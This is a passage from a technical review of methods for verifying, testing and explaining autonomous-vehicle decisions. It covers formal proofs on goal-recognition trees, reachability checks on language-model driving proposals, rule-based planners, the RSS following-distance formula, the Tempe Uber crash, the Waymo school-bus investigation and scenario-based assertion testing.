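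A correction to a property is easier to justify if it rests on a fact about traffic that someone could have stated without seeing the model's output. For example, Brewitt and colleagues had expected predictions to become more certain as a vehicle neared the junction. That property was mistaken, because an observer should become less certain if a car angles left and then carries on in its lane.

Lowering "most probable" to "above 0.2" has no such justification. Whether 0.2 is high enough depends on how the planner uses the prediction. If the vehicle pulls out only when the approaching car has less than a 5% chance of going straight on, the proof guarantees that it never pulls out in front of a car that GRIT places in the straight-on lane. If the planner's limit is 25%, the probability in the counterexample is below it, so the vehicle may pull out. Engineers should therefore derive the threshold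 from the planner before they run the solver.

Developers can keep weakening a property until it passes. "Above 0.2" could become "above 0.1" and eventually "above 0", which would hold for almost any model. A safety case that listed only the successful proofs would hide this weakening, so it should record the failed versions too. Kumar kept both a strict property, that the model should not predict ground movement at sites far from a free face (such as a riverbank) when shaking is weak, and a weaker version that applied only to flat ground. Kumar used the weaker version to find out how far a violation extended, not to replace the strict one.

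Repairing a model to satisfy its properties can make it less accurate. Kumar's first model was 82.5% accurate and violated all four properties. Kumar then retrained it so that stronger shaking could never lower the predicted risk, with similar constraints on two other inputs. Its accuracy fell to 69.3%, and it still violated three properties. A different type of model, with all four inputs constrained, satisfied three properties and was 67.2% accurate. A model that always predicted "no movement" would be 58% accurate, because the ground did not move at 58% of the sites. None of the 33 versions that Kumar trained satisfied every property while being more than 80% accurate. Driving models may not face the same trade-off, but engineers should measure accuracy again after each repair.

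### What the proofs leave out

GRIT's proofs assume the feature values are correct. The recordings came from drones above the junctions that could see every vehicle. A car has to estimate the same features from the road. If its sensors overestimated the angle in the counterexample by 0.02 radians (about one degree), the straight-on likelihood would be six times as high.

The choice of features also limits what a proof can reveal. GRIT has no feature for turn signals, so it makes the same prediction for two otherwise identical cars even if one is indicating left. No property stated in terms of GRIT's features can expose this weakness.

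The list of exits is another assumption. People marked the exits by hand, and the researchers discarded recordings of vehicles that reached none of them. If a driver pulls over to park, GRIT still divides all the probability among the marked exits. Its trees are also specific to four junctions, so there are no trees to run or verify at any other junction.

Finally, GRIT predicts what other vehicles will do but does not control the vehicle it runs on. Even with perfect predictions, that vehicle could pull out too late or brake too gently.

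### Hidden vehicles and new junctions

*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) introduces OGRIT, a successor to GRIT that addresses two of these gaps. A parked van may hide the area where an oncoming car could be, so OGRIT has extra features that record whether something is missing from view. A tree may use the speed of an oncoming vehicle only after checking that the relevant area is visible. OGRIT also trains one tree for each type of exit, such as "exit left", and uses that tree at every junction. A prediction takes 26 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 for GRIT.

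The solver proved two of three properties. The first is that, where a vehicle can go straight on or exit left, hiding the oncoming traffic never makes the prediction more certain. The second concerns a roundabout where the fourth exit is the road the vehicle came in on, an exit drivers rarely take. The solver proved that an exit known to be the fourth is never more likely than one whose number is hidden, but only for vehicles exactly 50 m from the exit and pointing straight along their lane.

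The third property concerned a vehicle stopped at a junction. If oncoming traffic is hidden, the vehicle may be waiting to turn right across it (the formula seems to assume driving on the left). If the road is visibly clear, the vehicle has no such reason to wait, so a right turn should be less probable. The solver found a counterexample in which another stopped vehicle 8.5 m ahead would explain the stop in either case. The property clearly needs an added condition that nothing is blocking the way. The printed formula also has the inequality the wrong way round and omits the condition that the vehicle has stopped.

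The evidence that OGRIT works at new junctions is limited. The test on an unfamiliar dataset used a version trained with a single feature, the angle to the exit. The three properties concern other features, so the test does not show that a model with those properties also works at new junctions.

### Including the vehicle's own motion

To prove that a vehicle stays safe, engineers have to follow the effects of its decisions over time. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision trees that control simple simulated systems. It divides the set of all possible starting states according to the tree's leaves, so that each piece has one action. It then calculates where each piece could be one step later, and repeats the process. If no piece reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps, the tree is safe for that many steps. The calculation slightly enlarges the pieces,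 so a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps. Six trees had nearly perfect average scores. The method proved all six safe for the first ten steps, the period Bastani and colleagues had used in their proof, but proved none safe for all 200. For one tree, König and colleagues found real failures in 12 of 100 million sampled starts, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

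They also use counterexamples to repair the trees. They trace each failure back to earlier states and start half of the training runs there, because by the moment of failure it is too late to recover. On the Mountain Car task, this produced a provably successful tree in 53 of 60 attempts. The same procedure without counterexamples succeeded in 46, so most of the benefit came from further training and repeated checks. On the pole task, the repaired trees were provably safe for longer, but their average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

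Other recent methods change when verification happens. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) verifies a controller throughout training, because a finished controller may be impossible to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs a finished controller, taking into account that the necessary change may be several steps before the failure.

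König and colleagues' proofs require an exact model of how the system moves, which is much easier to write for a pole on a cart than for city traffic. Manganaris and colleagues report that such methods have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, including simplified cars. Many of the tools also cannot yet handle the transformer and diffusion networks behind the most capable robot policies.

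### Including the camera

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, include sensing in the proof. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. At points along a road, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, and blended the two images in any proportion from 0 to 100%. They calculated the largest average steering error that any choice of blends could cause, and compared it with the error that would take the car out of its lane.

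The first version of the property limited the error in the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well, so the revised version limits the average error along the route. Its one adjustable constant was set using test drives on a highway and then kept the same for a second road. This is a better way to revise a property than weakening it until it passes, because the second road provides an independent check. The comparison is trivial in clear weather. In other conditions, the calculation agreed with the test drives in all six cases on the highway and four of six on the second road. In the other two, it did not approve a network that drove safely.

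One of the agreements may be partly luck. A network trained only in clear weather left its lane in fog on every lap of the second road. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to an excessive steering error at 41% fog, but those laps were in full fog, where the calculated error was only 69% of the limit. They identify describing the disturbance as the main obstacle to such proofs. For example, they left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, and a blend of two fixed images cannot represent that randomness.

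### Checking recordings instead

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) checks written rules against recordings of what a system did, because a regulator may have no access to the model. The rules use signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that involve time, such as "if the car leaves the track, it must return within 60 time steps". Each recording gets a score for the margin by which it satisfies or breaks a rule. Under a speed limit of 90 km/h, for example, a score of −12 means the car reached 102 km/h.

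Sakano and colleagues tested a policy that drives in the video game *Mario Kart*, used the scores to decide which penalties to strengthen, and retrained it. Out of 100 runs, the number that obeyed the track rule rose from 8 to 99, and the number that obeyed the speed limit rose from 30 to 83. They also improved a small wheeled robot the same way. Across all six rules, the tables show an average gain of 39.5 percentage points, although the abstract gives 43.8%.

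This method checks only recorded runs, so it is testing, although the paper calls it verification. With one failure in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. After retraining, the car left the track far less often, but the worst score on the track rule was still −19, so the remaining failure was as bad as the worst one before retraining.

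## Letting written rules choose or veto the vehicle's actions

Engineers who write the driving rules themselves do not have to check whether the rules match a model. A written rule that selects a manoeuvre, or blocks one that another program proposed, accurately explains that step because it is the code that ran. But the perception system still has to determine whether the rule's conditions hold, another program still has to turn "brake" into a trajectory, and the rule itself may be a bad one.

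### A planner made of rules

*A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes a planner that ran on the University of Waterloo's Level 3 test vehicle. It picks one of seven manoeuvres, from driving at a target speed to an emergency stop. The rules form two layers. The first proposes manoeuvres, and the planner keeps only the most cautious one. The second sets details such as where to stop.

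In their example, the vehicle approaches an intersection at 35 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. There is a stop line, and a pedestrian is on the crossing. Three first-layer rules apply:

- In any situation, drive at the speed limit.
- If the vehicle is approaching an intersection and the crossing is obstructed, slow to a halt at the end of the lane.
- If the vehicle is approaching an intersection with a stop line, slow to a halt at the line.

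Halting is more cautious than driving at the limit, so the first proposal is discarded. The second layer allows a stop at the end of the lane only if no rule has called for a stop at the line, so the final command is to halt at the stop line.

A log of these rules would be complete and correct, but easy to misread. A reader who sees the pedestrian in the log will probably conclude that the vehicle stopped for her, when it would have stopped at the line anyway. Even when the rules themselves choose the vehicle's actions, an investigator has to ask what would have changed the decision.

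An algorithm helped write the rules. Experts labelled 683 scenes with the right behaviour, and the algorithm started from very broad rules and added conditions until every scene received its label. The result was 330 manoeuvre rules and 16 rules for the details. This guarantees the right behaviour only in those 683 scenes. When the vehicle misbehaves, engineers can find the rules responsible, add the new scene without its irrelevant details, and run the algorithm again. Bouchard and colleagues warn that this may not fix even the original mistake, so the engineers have to retest.

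The vehicle drove 110 km on busy public roads, and the safety driver intervened 58 times, or about once every 1.9 km. That distance is much more informative than the paper's figure of roughly 98% autonomy, which uses a measure from earlier work at Nvidia that counts each intervention as six seconds of human driving.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that carefully designed rule-based planners remain highly competitive. It pairs one with a language model that can reason about ambiguous traffic.

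### An adviser for the Highway Code

A rule system can also leave the choice of action to another program. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) presents RoTRA, which provides a vehicle with the UK Highway Code's requirements and recommendations at any given moment. Manufacturers can connect RoTRA to any driving system without publishing their own source code.

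The vehicle sends RoTRA a situation *s*, made up of a context ("standard" or "emergency"), a list of beliefs such as "the light is red", and a list of intentions such as "approaching a traffic light". A rule *r* applies if the contexts match and

beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*) and intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*)

A rule applies only if everything it mentions appears in the vehicle's message. RoTRA then returns the actions of all rules that apply. It labels each action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only advises it. In seriously reduced visibility, for example, the vehicle must switch on its headlights and should switch on its fog lights.

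Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Code and turned the relevant ones into 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They left out rules that do not apply to a computer, such as the advice against tinted glasses. A query took about a millisecond.

Collenette and colleagues then tested two simulated drivers on a simple grid of roads. One followed all the advice, and the other, which they call "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules. Both stopped at red lights, but the second stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The second driver broke none of the specific legal duties that RoTRA could express, but the researchers would have failed it in a driving test.

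RoTRA's advice explains an action only if the vehicle follows that advice. Collenette and colleagues suggest proving that the control software never ignores a "must". This would turn the advice into a veto, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Checking a language model's proposals

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) lets a language model propose actions and uses mathematics to veto the unsafe ones. A program describes the scene in words, and the language model returns three actions ranked from best to worst. Each combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, go left or go right).

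SANDRA translates each action into a formula of temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in lane", for instance, becomes

**G**(*a* > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ **G**(in current lane)

where *a* is the acceleration and **G** means "at every moment until the end of the planning period". Traffic rules in the same notation can be joined to the formula.

SANDRA then performs reachability analysis. Starting from the vehicle's present state, it calculates every position and speed the vehicle could have one time step later while obeying the formula, and removes those that would overlap with another road user. It repeats this for each further time step. If nothing is left at some step, the vehicle cannot carry out the action safely, and SANDRA moves on to the next proposal. If all the proposals fail, or the language model takes too long, the vehicle follows a separately computed fail-safe trajectory, such as braking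 to a standstill.

In one test, a car approached an intersection at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. That choice failed because the set of reachable states was empty after 2.4 seconds, as the car ahead would have filled the remaining space. The second choice, to keep the same speed and change lane, failed for a similar reason, and the third, to slow down in the same lane, passed.

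SANDRA's vetoes are more certain than its approvals because its simplified model of the car can do everything a real car can do and somewhat more. An empty set of safe movements therefore proves that the real car has no safe option. A non-empty set could contain only movements that the real car cannot make, so the planner still has to find an actual trajectory. The long-term guarantee comes from the fail-safe trajectory.

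The results also depend on how SANDRA predicts other traffic. It can assume each vehicle's most likely movement or allow for a whole set of possible movements. The table compares these options with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without such checks, in three simulated highway settings. The first has moderate traffic on four lanes, and the other two have denser traffic on four and five lanes. Each figure for a setting comes from 30 six-second runs, and the distances cover only runs without a collision.

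| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance travelled (m) | Time steps on fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% / 53% / 77% | 117 / 95 / 102 | – |
| SANDRA, likely movements | 83% / 73% / 83% | 114 / 94 / 99 | 6.5% / 6.8% / 7.3% |
| SANDRA, likely movements, traffic rules | 100% / 97% / 100% | 84 / 68 / 73 | 25.2% / 25.0% / 26.1% |
| SANDRA, all possible movements | 100% / 100% / 100% | 114 / 89 / 86 | 3.8% / 7.4% / 7.9% |
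| SANDRA, all possible movements, traffic rules | 100% / 100% / 100% | 86 / 70 / 72 | 25.9% / 26.9% / 25.8% |

Allowing for every possible movement eliminated collisions and only slightly reduced the distance travelled. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance much more, because the vehicle spent about a quarter of its time on the fail-safe action. Even then, it satisfied all three traffic rules in only about 20 of 30 time steps. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to scenarios that began with the cars too close together.

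The language model contributes little to safety. A safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, while the large language model (GPT-4o) took 5.56 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 77 m. A small local model cut this to 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane without a language model was faster than running a language model. The language model supplies a preference among the actions. SANDRA can truthfully explain why it rejected an action, but not why the language model preferred it.

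### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules before the vehicle drives. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the work among three copies of a model with different instructions. The first writes tactics in plain English, such as when to change lane. The second turns them into a decision tree in Python. After a crash in the simulator, the third decides whether the tactic or the code was at fault and suggests a correction.

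The tree then controls the car on its own and takes less than a millionth of a second per decision, compared with 12 to 14 seconds for DiLu. In moderate traffic, ADRD drove safely for an average of 25.2 seconds, against 23.0 for DiLu and 10.9 for a network trained by trial and error. In the densest traffic, the averages were 13.6, 10.1 and 5.5 seconds. Even ADRD's results are far below what driving on a real road would require.

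The vehicle runs code rather than the English tactics, so a reader who wants to know what it will do has to read the code, as with Autoware's flowchart. This becomes difficult as the tree gets deeper. When Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive driving style and made the traffic denser, the tree's depth rose from 10 to 34. The repair process also learns only from crashes that the simulator produces.

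### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to define safe driving in a few formal rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules cover following other vehicles, cutting in, right of way, and areas with limited visibility. Any planner can propose actions, and RSS restricts them when the situation becomes dangerous.

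For a vehicle that follows another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*₍f₎² / 2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear vehicle, *v*₍f₎ the speed of the front one, and *ρ* the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst on every count. The rear vehicle accelerates at *a* throughout its response time and then brakes at only *b*, the least it promises to manage, while the front vehicle brakes at *B*, the hardest it reasonably could.

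Suppose both travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear vehicle covers 6.9 m at its original speed during the response time and another 0.25 m because it accelerates. It then needs 18.5 m to stop from its new speed of 14.9 m/s. The front vehicle stops in 12.1 m. The required gap is therefore

6.9 + 0.25 + 18.5 − 12.1 ≈ 13.6 m

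which is slightly less than one second of driving. If the gap falls below this, the rear vehicle must brake until it has restored the distance.

Unlike the 30 m in the crossing rule, this threshold changes with speed, and its assumptions are stated explicitly, so readers can dispute them. The required gap depends heavily on these assumptions, rising to 22.9 m if the rear vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². SANDRA uses a similar formula, based on German traffic law, that leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the numbers above, it would require only 11.0 m. A proof that a vehicle always keeps its RSS distance therefore depends on particular values of *b* and *B*, which a wet road or a worn tyre can make wrong.

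### Vague terms

Most traffic law does not include formulas. One of the beliefs that a vehicle can send to RoTRA is "roadAheadClear", and its correct meaning depends on the planned manoeuvre. Stopping from 50 km/h requires about 23 m of empty road. Overtaking at 80 km/h might take six seconds, which requires about 270 m if another car is approaching at the same speed. A programmer has to choose the distance, and that choice largely determines whether overtaking is safe. An explanation such as "the road ahead was clear, so the vehicle overtook" does not reveal which distance was used.

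Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) met the same difficulty in *Mind the Gaps* when they translated the Highway Code's junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. Rule 171 says that drivers must stop at a stop line, which is easy to formalise, and should then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". A human driver understands intuitively what a safe gap is, but Sartor and colleagues note that an automated one may need extra common-sense rules. Collenette and colleagues leave the legal duty to be considerate undefined.

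Formalising a vague term can also change its meaning. German law forbids abrupt braking without a reason. In SANDRA's version, a reason exists whenever the vehicle is performing a fail-safe action, so the vehicle's own decision to brake counts as the reason. Most drivers would expect the reason to be something on the road.

### Conflicts and exceptions

Two sensible rules can require incompatible actions. When Lin and colleagues added traffic rules to the intersection example, the third proposal also failed. The car was following so closely that it could restore the legal gap only by braking abruptly, which another rule prohibited. No action satisfied both rules, so the car made a fail-safe stop.

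A ranking of rules can resolve such conflicts if someone has written the right one. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit ranking in the Highway Code, in which a police officer's signals override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. RoTRA does not include this ranking or check for conflicts, so a vehicle could receive contradictory advice. The Waterloo planner uses a simpler principle and chooses the most cautious manoeuvre. This works well at an empty junction but can be wrong when the cautious choice blocks an ambulance coming from behind.

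*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) gives each action default conditions and exceptions that can block it. For example, a vehicle behind a slow car changes lane by default unless the other lane is occupied. This is close to how people explain driving, and the program can print the chain of rules behind each decision.

Kothawade and colleagues catalogued 35 rules and state that, in theory, their system will never make a wrong decision as long as the rules and inputs are correct. That is true, but nearly all of the difficulty is in making sure the rules and inputs are correct.

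Some exceptions also depend on facts that only a person can judge afterwards. In Sartor and colleagues' system, one part therefore records possible violations and another decides whether each was punishable. The same formal rules can be used to judge test runs before release.

### Missing rules

A missing rule is harder to notice than a conflict because the program keeps running. In the Waterloo example, the rule to drive at the speed limit always applies, so the vehicle follows it if no other rule covers a hazard.

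About 64% of the interventions in the Waterloo road test (some 37 of 58) happened because the vehicle met a situation outside its operational design domain. Most of these involved road users that the prototype could not detect, including bicycles, animals and heavy vehicles. Of the 330 manoeuvre rules, 111 command an emergency stop. Sixty-three of those only check that the software's description of the surroundings is well formed and consistent. The other 48 mark the limits of the domain, but they cannot help if the vehicle does not detect that it has crossed a limit.

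A later Waterloo thesis, *Autonomous Driving System Rule Learning Using Expert-Defined Causality*, makes the search for missing rules more systematic. An expert lists the ways the planner might violate a requirement and writes a template rule for each. When a violation occurs in simulation, the learning algorithm refines the conditions of the matching template, so the method still depends on the expert having anticipated the violation. The resulting planner did better on the supplied requirements than InterFuser, a leading neural network, even when it used InterFuser's imperfect vision.

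### Wrong predicates

The other 36% of interventions in the road test, about 21, had a different cause. The vehicle sometimes waited indefinitely at an intersection because its tracker could not distinguish a parked vehicle from a slow-moving one. Giving way to a car that has priority and waiting when in doubt are both good practices, but combined with an unreliable predicate they produced a deadlock.

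Collenette et al., Sartor et al. and Kothawade et al. all assume that the inputs to their rules are correct. RoTRA's definition makes missing inputs especially hard to notice. For example, if the vehicle fails to report poor visibility, the headlight rule does not apply and RoTRA returns no warning. Collenette et al. add that a manufacturer could deliberately supply false inputs, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests.

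### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The vehicle was then some 110 m away, travelling at 44 mph (about 71 km/h). With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 42 m to stop from that speed, so it could have begun to react as late as 2.1 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time.

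The Board reconstructed what the software had concluded at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
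| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object after each change and never detected that she was steadily crossing the road.

The software also had no case for pedestrians away from marked crossings, so it could not classify Herzberg as one. A rule such as "if a pedestrian is crossing, yield" could not have applied to her, however carefully engineers had written or proved it. A more general rule, "if an object is moving into the vehicle's path, brake", would have applied only in the last 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop.

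Another written rule then made the software hold off braking for one second after it detected an emergency, in case the alarm was false. During that second, the software checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. When the second was over, even full braking could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases, the design called only for a warning and a gradual slowdown. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

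The Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. For most of those 5.6 seconds, an explanation such as "there is a stationary object outside the vehicle's path, so continue" would have accurately described the software's reasoning but not what was happening on the road.

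### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the signals end. The rule is easy to state, and few people would dispute it.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta illegally passed a stopped school bus. According to the agency's opening document, the taxi first stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it and past the extended stop arm while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles that autumn, including five in November, after the company had told the district it had updated the software.

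Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The district recorded further violations after the fix, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

The Atlanta taxi stopped at first, so it seems to have detected the bus. It could then have lost track of the signals, which would be a wrong predicate. Or it could have treated the bus as an obstacle to drive around once the way looked clear, which would be a missing condition that the vehicle must remain stopped. A written veto on passing the bus would prevent only the second error. The repeated violations also show that even a rule this simple can take more than one attempt to enforce across a fleet.

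### Two systems from 2026

The technology company Motional and researchers at MIT instead explain a learned planner in terms that people understand. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's account of the work, describes CW-Net, a method that translates the planner's internal reasoning into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The research appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

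In tests on a private track, safety drivers who received the explanations predicted the vehicle's behaviour more accurately, and a larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because predictions can be checked against what the vehicle does.

Zewe also reports that the concepts describe the planner's decisions faithfully and leave its driving performance unchanged. People's better predictions offer some support for faithfulness, but a concept that only tends to accompany braking would also help people predict braking. Greater safety on public roads has yet to be established, and Motional itself only hopes that CW-Net will be a step towards systems that are more transparent, predictable and "ultimately safer to integrate into our lives".

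Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, reports that Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, has demonstrated a system with Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies. The system converts traffic laws into machine-readable rules, and a reasoning program called RDFox continuously checks the vehicle's behaviour against them. The companies present it as a way to give regulators definite evidence of why a vehicle made every decision.

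That is a company claim, and it goes beyond what the design alone can support. If RDFox checks a separate planner's actions, it can show which traffic rules an action obeyed or broke and explain why it blocked an action, but not why the planner chose a particular legal action when others may also have been legal. Its results also depend on the facts it receives. Given the Tempe vehicle's list of objects, such a checker would probably have found nothing wrong until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

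## Testing explanations in driving scenarios

The Tempe vehicle's software did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. A simulated test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing might have exposed this before the vehicle drove on public roads. Scenario tests run the driving system through a specified traffic situation and record what it does. They work on any system, including networks far too large for a solver to check, but each run covers only one set of circumstances.

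### From a rule to 400 runs

Engineers describe driving scenarios at four levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) takes these levels from the earlier PEGASUS project. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian is at the crossing as the vehicle approaches". An abstract scenario expresses that description in a formal language. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range of values, and a concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value so that a simulator can run it.

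The crossing rule ("if a pedestrian is at the crossing and the crossing is less than 30 m away, brake") already supplies most of a functional scenario. To turn it into a logical one, engineers list everything that could vary and mark which items the rule names. They then check two things:

- When a condition that the rule names stops being true, the vehicle should no longer brake. If it still brakes, that condition was probably not the reason.
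- When something that the rule does not name changes, the vehicle should brake just as before. If it doesn't, the rule has left something out.

A test of whether the vehicle brakes for pedestrians must use a scene with no other reason to brake. If the crossing had a red light, the vehicle would stop whether or not anyone was there, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that pedestrians don't affect its braking.

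Suppose the engineers choose 20 pedestrian positions, five speeds from 10 to 50 km/h and four light levels (bright, overcast, dusk and night). Testing every combination takes 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 runs. In 12 of the positions the pedestrian is on the crossing or waiting at its edge, and in the other eight elsewhere on the pavement.

| Pedestrian | Light and speed | Runs | Where braking starts | Outcome |
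|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | All | 160 | No braking | Drives on |
| At the crossing | Bright, overcast or dusk; all speeds | 180 | 30 m away | Stops in time |
| At the crossing | Night; 10 to 40 km/h | 48 | 22 m away | Stops in time |
| At the crossing | Night; 50 km/h | 12 | 22 m away | Stops late, about 1 m onto the crossing |

The 160 runs with nobody at the crossing support the rule, because the vehicle does not brake when the pedestrian is elsewhere. The 12 late stops, all at night, count against it. The same 12 positions produce no late stops at 50 km/h in better light, so the rule is missing a condition on light.

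Counting only late stops understates the problem, because the vehicle braked 8 m too late in all 60 night runs with someone at the crossing. At lower speeds, it still had enough room to stop in time. Engineers should record when braking starts as well as where the vehicle stops. Adding "except at night" to the rule would make the explanation more accurate but would not make the vehicle safer.

A grid of runs also leaves out some conditions. This one has no rain, children or parked vans. *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) presents software that can help find such gaps. It sorts recorded drives into classes by which conditions held, reports the share of possible classes that occurred, and lists pairs of conditions that never occurred together. It can find a missing pair, such as "pedestrian"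 and "wet road", only if someone has listed both conditions.

The result also depends on how each condition is programmed. Schallau and Naujokat's check for "pedestrian crossed" is true if, at any moment, a pedestrian is in the vehicle's lane and no more than 10 m ahead. A pedestrian standing still in the lane or walking along it would count as crossing.

A concrete run may also fail to produce the situation that the engineers intended. A pedestrian might reach the crossing only after the vehicle has passed, and the run would then look like a success. RoadLogic, Bartocci and colleagues' open-source tool, guards against this. A solver turns an abstract scenario into a rough plan, and a motion planner drives the simulated vehicles along it. A monitor then checks the recorded run against the original description, and the tool keeps only the runs that match. In their example, an overtaking car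 has to start 10 to 20 m behind another and finish 5 to 10 m ahead of it.

### Deciding whether a run passes

Four hundred runs are too many for people to judge by eye, so a program needs an exact test of what counts as a pass. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, derive such tests, called assertions, from the UK Highway Code. They distinguish four types:

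- An invariant must hold throughout the run, as in "the vehicle never touches a pedestrian".
- An execution condition must hold at a particular moment, such as when the vehicle crosses the centre line.
- A pre-condition must hold before that moment. For example, the indicators must have been on for five seconds before the vehicle enters an exit lane.
- A post-condition must hold afterwards. For the crossing rule, this could be "the vehicle is braking within half a second of both conditions becoming true".

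They work through a clause of Rule 163, on overtaking, that tells drivers to "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake". They first isolate the clause, since a single rule can need five to ten separate assertions. They then rephrase it to ask how far the vehicle is from the one in front as it starts to cross the centre line, which an observer could measure. Next, they write the answer as logic. At every time step when the vehicle's outline overlaps the centre line, the gap must exceed the vehicle's thinking distance plus its braking distance. Finally, people review the logic by hand, because there is no other way to check that it means the same as the English.

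Rule 163 of the Highway Code gives no figure for "too close", so Harper and colleagues use the stopping distance, which they calculate from the Code's table for human drivers. An automated vehicle that reacts faster than a person could fail an assertion based on this distance while driving safely.

Rule 162 requires drivers to make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before they overtake. Whether an overtake is judged to comply depends on the driving style assumed. Harper and colleagues simulated three overtakes at 25 mph (40 km/h) with an oncoming car at different distances, and compared each distance with the distance needed for a relaxed, medium or aggressive overtake.

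| What happened | Distance to oncoming car at the start | Relaxed | Medium | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe overtake | 76 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss, within 1 m | 58 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Head-on collision | 36 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The near miss passes if the tester assumes an aggressive overtake, which would have been quicker than the one the vehicle made. A tester who cannot see the vehicle's plan has to guess which column applies. Some clauses cannot be tested by observing the vehicle. For example, Rule 163 also tells drivers not to assume that they can simply follow another overtaking vehicle, but a recording of movements does not show what a driver assumed. Harper and colleagues left such clauses out because automated vehicles have no standard way to communicate their reasons.

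An assertion also needs reliable data. Harper and colleagues applied their assertions to video from a car whose human driver had to abandon an overtake when an oncoming car emerged from a dip in the road. The assertions about the oncoming car changed from pass to fail as it appeared, then returned to pass for a few frames because the car was small in the picture and it was raining lightly. During those frames, a vehicle that relied on the assertions to abort the manoeuvre would have received a false signal that it was safe to continue.

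Small choices in the code also matter. Klampfl and Wotawa (2024), in *Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation*, built a monitor that checks a simulated vehicle every 0.1 seconds against parts of the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and reports which requirement the vehicle has broken. They print two versions of the speeding rule. One flags speeds above the limit and the other flags speeds at or above it, so a car driving at exactly 50 in a 50 zone passes the first and fails the second.

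### Scoring how nearly a run failed

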